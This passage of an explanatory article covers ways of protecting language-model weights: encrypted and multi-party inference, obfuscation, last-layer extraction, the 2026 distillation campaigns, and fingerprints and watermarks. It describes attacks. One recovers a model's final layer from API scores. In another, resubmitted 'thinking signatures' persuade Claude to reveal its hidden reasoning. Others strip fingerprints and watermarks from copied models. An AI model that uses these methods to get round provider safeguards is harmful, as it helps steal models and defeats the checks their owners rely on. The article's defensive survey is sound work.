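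This toy scheme isn't secure. An attacker who guesses both weights correctly can subtract them from the ciphertexts, and the largest number that divides both results is the key. Real schemes add a small random error to each ciphertext, which makes this attack fail. The errors grow with each calculation, and after enough multiplications they would make the answer impossible to decrypt correctly. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids this with bootstrapping, a slow procedure that reduces the error in a ciphertext so that the calculation can continue.

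FHE schemes suited to neural networks offer only addition and multiplication. A language model also needs other operations, such as the exponentials in its attention layers, so developers approximate these with polynomials. A more accurate polynomial usually needs more multiplications, and therefore more bootstrapping.

### Who holds the key

In the example, the phone can't decrypt its own result. If the company gave it the key, the phone's owner could decrypt the weights too. Instead, the phone has to send every result to the company for decryption, so it can no longer work offline.

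The phone can keep the answer private by adding a random number before sending the result and subtracting it afterwards. But its owner can then cheat by sending an encrypted weight instead of a result. If he adds 100 to 27,246, the company decrypts 27,346 and returns 103. He subtracts 100 to get the first weight. Before decrypting anything, the company would need evidence that the ciphertext came from a permitted calculation, such as a proof of correct inference, which is itself slow to produce.

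Most published systems give the key to the user instead. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model with ordinary weights, and the user decrypts the answer. This suits the hospital if it wants to use the company's hosted model without revealing patient records. It also takes less computation, because multiplying a ciphertext by a known weight is much faster than multiplying two ciphertexts. However, it doesn't hide the weights from whoever operates the server. It does hide them from the user, but an ordinary API already does that.

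### How fast encrypted language models run

Encrypted inference has improved quickly but is still far too slow for a chatbot. In 2025, a system called THOR took 10.4 minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base on one GPU. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis (unrelated to the tool of the same name for marking models in apps), which ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token input with one H100. THOR took 1,651.9 seconds on the same task, and Themis was 4.51 times as fast, so it needed about six minutes.

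An H100 can process the same input without encryption in well under a tenth of a second, so encryption makes processing thousands of times slower. If every new token took six minutes, a 100-token answer would take about ten hours. *Cachemir* (2026) aims to reduce this time by keeping encrypted intermediate results for reuse, as ordinary serving software does with unencrypted ones. It tests models up to Llama 3 8B on one A100 GPU, but it calculates the speed of competing systems from operation counts instead of running them in full, so the comparisons are approximate.

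Ciphertexts also take up a lot of space. With *Cachemir*'s settings, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and consists of two lists of 65,536 coefficients, each with up to 1,763 bits:

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 231 million bits ≈ 28.9 MB

The same 32,768 numbers would take 65.5 KB in a 16-bit format, so encryption makes them about 440 times larger. At that rate, the company's 2.3 GB phone model would grow to about 1 TB. A 128-token prompt for Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 numbers per token, would fill 16 ciphertexts, an upload of up to 460 MB. Compression can reduce these sizes, but the encrypted weights still won't fit on a phone.

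Using more GPUs can shorten the wait but costs more. *TurboFHE* (2026) presents a program that works out how to divide an encrypted calculation among several GPUs, based on measured computing and transfer times. The paper still describes FHE inference as needing a lot of computation and memory.

### Splitting the model between parties

Secure multi-party computation hides each weight by splitting it into random shares. Suppose two servers use arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and the company wants to hide the weight 3. It gives one server the random number 71 and the other 33, because 71 + 33 = 104, which wraps around to 3. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. To multiply the weight by 2, each server doubles its own share, which gives 41 and 66 after wrapping around. These add up to 107, which wraps around to 6.

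Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and the servers have to exchange messages. The usual method uses random numbers prepared and shared out beforehand. A language model needs so many of these exchanges, especially outside its weighted sums, that the network often limits how fast it runs.

The company could place the shares with two cloud providers. A thief would then have to break into both, but the providers could recover the whole model if they pooled their shares. The user's device could instead be one of the parties. The device would need a fast, constant connection to the company. If the user didn't mind revealing the prompt, the company could answer it much more cheaply through its API.

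| System | Model | Who calculates | Time for one pass through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR (FHE, 2025) | BERT-Base, 110 million weights | One server with a GPU | 10.4 minutes |
| Themis (FHE, 2026) | Llama 3 8B | One server with an H100 | About 6 minutes |
| PUMA (multi-party, 2023) | LLaMA 7B | Three servers | About 5 minutes |
| SIGMA (multi-party, 2024) | Llama 2 13B | Two parties with GPUs | 44 seconds, after preparation |

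The times aren't directly comparable because the inputs and hardware differ. PUMA's servers exchanged nearly 2 GB to produce one token, so a 100-token answer could require almost 200 GB of traffic. In 2025, another multi-party system, SHAFT, matched SIGMA's speed with 25 to 41% less communication. Other researchers are changing the model itself. *FESC* (2026), for example, handles long texts with encrypted state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

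### Obfuscating the program

Homomorphic encryption needs a key holder to decrypt the answer, and multi-party computation needs a second party online. An obfuscated program would need neither. The phone could run it offline and produce readable answers, but the phone's owner couldn't work out the weights from the program's code. The app obfuscation tools described earlier don't guarantee this.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can disguise every program so that having its code reveals no more than submitting inputs to it would. For some specially constructed programs, anyone who has the code can learn a secret that someone who can only submit inputs can't, however well the developer disguises the code. Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody should be able to tell which of two programs an obfuscated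 version came from if both are the same size and always give the same answers. This doesn't directly guarantee that a model's weights stay hidden, though it would hide any difference between two sets of weights that always produced the same answers.

Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build this weaker kind from mathematical assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded, but their result is theoretical. The first working obfuscator, from 2014, took hours to process programs that did little more than compare a short input with a secret value. Cryptographers later found attacks on the mathematical tools it used. No demonstrated method comes close to handling a model with a billion weights.

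Even a perfectly obfuscated model would still be a file. A thief couldn't extract the weights or easily retrain the model, but he could copy the file to another machine and use it there without a licence. He could also query it as often as he liked, because no server would count the queries.

### Recovering a model's last layer

Answers can reveal actual weights if they contain enough detail. Before choosing a word, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers by its final layer of weights.

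Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the short list has two numbers. The first two words' scores are those two numbers, and the third word's score is their sum. The lists (2, 5) and (4, 1) give the scores (2, 5, 7) and (4, 1, 5). Someone who sees only the scores soon notices that the third is always the sum of the other two. From this they learn that the short list has two numbers and how the scores depend on each other.

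The final layer of Llama 3.2 1B turns a list of 2,048 numbers into 128,256 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 2,048 sets of scores can use standard linear algebra to find the length of the list and reconstruct the layer, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. This layer contains about 263 million weights, a fifth of the model. The attacker learns nothing directly about the earlier layers.

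Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The APIs reported probabilities for only a few likely tokens, but customers could also raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers worked out the full set of scores by raising different tokens in turn. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models and learned that the lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

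OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. A provider can block this method by ignoring customers' adjustments when it reports probabilities, or by not reporting probabilities. Homomorphic encryption could make such an attack possible again. In a simple design, the user decrypts the scores for the whole vocabulary and chooses the next token on his own device, so he sees more than an API customer would.

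### Distillation campaigns in 2026

A competitor can copy much of what a model can do without access to its scores or weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. These are Anthropic's minimum counts:

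| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
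| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

Other American companies have described similar activity. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini, according to Just Security.

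On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, that distillation was a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commercial activity (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*).

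The companies themselves said little. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported on the dispute in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July, Moonshot had made no statement about the accusations over its Kimi K3 model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*.

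Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Anthropic attributes the campaigns using network addresses, payment details and information attached to requests, but it hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims about that model. According to the US advisory, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus.

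The advisory's dates are also a problem. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the early 2025 release date the advisory gives for R1.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained, either. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the results.

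### Why encryption can't stop this

Distillation uses only the model's answers, which customers are supposed to receive. Encryption can keep an answer from everyone else, but the customer must be able to read it and can then save it to train another model.

Anthropic's attempt to hide Claude's reasoning shows how the model itself can undo this kind of protection. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps are valuable training data. Instead of the raw text, Anthropic gave the customer a "thinking signature" that the API could use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signatures, submitted them in new sessions and persuaded Claude to write out the reasoning. Anthropic's own system retrieved the text for the model, so they didn't need to break any encryption.

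Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from editing anything in a conversation that comes before the encrypted reasoning. Attackers had often made such edits to get Claude to reveal that reasoning. The change blocks this method, but the model still has to read its own reasoning to continue the conversation.

Homomorphic encryption would make distillation harder to detect, because a provider that can't read the prompts can't notice that thousands of accounts are asking similar questions. The provider could still count the requests and see who sent them.

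### What limits and account checks can do

**Limits on queries** make distillation harder but don't prevent it. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, by Anthropic's count. That's about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy programming tool could also produce. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to send as many. That may be feasible, since Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

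Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The US agencies advise companies to share the patterns they find, because a distiller can spread its requests over several providers.

**Reduced outputs** give a distiller less to learn from. Most customers lose little when a provider withholds token probabilities. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it, but this also leaves less for customers who want to check how it reached an answer. The US agencies even recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that distillers already test answers for such countermeasures.

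**Account checks** make it harder to replace banned accounts. Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. A reseller can still pass the check with a real person's documents, and a company that buys saved conversations doesn't need an account.

None of these limits works well for the phone model, because the phone's owner can query it offline. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a small number of queries may reveal something valuable. In its tests on small neural networks, 100 random inputs revealed 90.5% of the possible outputs on one task and 100% on another. In a real app, those outputs might be a bank's confidential credit card offers. Training a surrogate takes more queries, typically thousands for small models.

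SODA also includes an on-device detector, which identified misuse with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries. Atrey and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't inspect the app's memory, but an owner with full control of the phone can inspect it.

### Proving that someone copied the model

A company that finds a suspiciously similar model can check it for marks the company put in its own model. The right kind of mark depends on whether the thief took the weights or only collected the original model's answers.

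To identify stolen weights, the company can use a fingerprint, a set of secret questions to which it has trained the model to give unusual replies, like a harmless backdoor. If an unrelated model would give each expected reply 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of ten matching replies would be 1 in 10²⁰. The company should prepare its evidence before any dispute, because otherwise the accused can claim that the company searched for matching answers afterwards. It can publish a digest of the questions and replies with a reliable date, then reveal them when it makes the accusation.

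Fingerprints can survive ordinary fine-tuning. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-weight Llama model without noticeably reducing its quality, and many still worked after further training on standard data. Having many is useful because the company reveals each fingerprint it uses in a test.

Deliberate removal is a harder test for fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues acted as a dishonest operator of a stolen model and defeated all ten recent schemes they attacked, while keeping the model useful. For example, an operator can block replies that look out of place. A matching fingerprint is still strong evidence of copying, but a missing one doesn't rule it out.

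A fingerprint in the weights usually doesn't carry over to a distilled model, because the distiller never asks the secret questions, so the company can watermark the answers as well. Its software uses a secret key to favour certain tokens slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern in text that still reads normally. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up part of the pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that they could detect this pattern with high confidence in an open-weight model even if only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

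A careful distiller can remove this mark too. Pan, Liu and colleagues (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025) eliminated inherited watermarks either by rewriting the training text to target the watermark or by cancelling the pattern as the distilled model generated answers. The second method preserved what the model had learned from the original. Watermarks work best against distillers who don't know about them or don't try to remove them.
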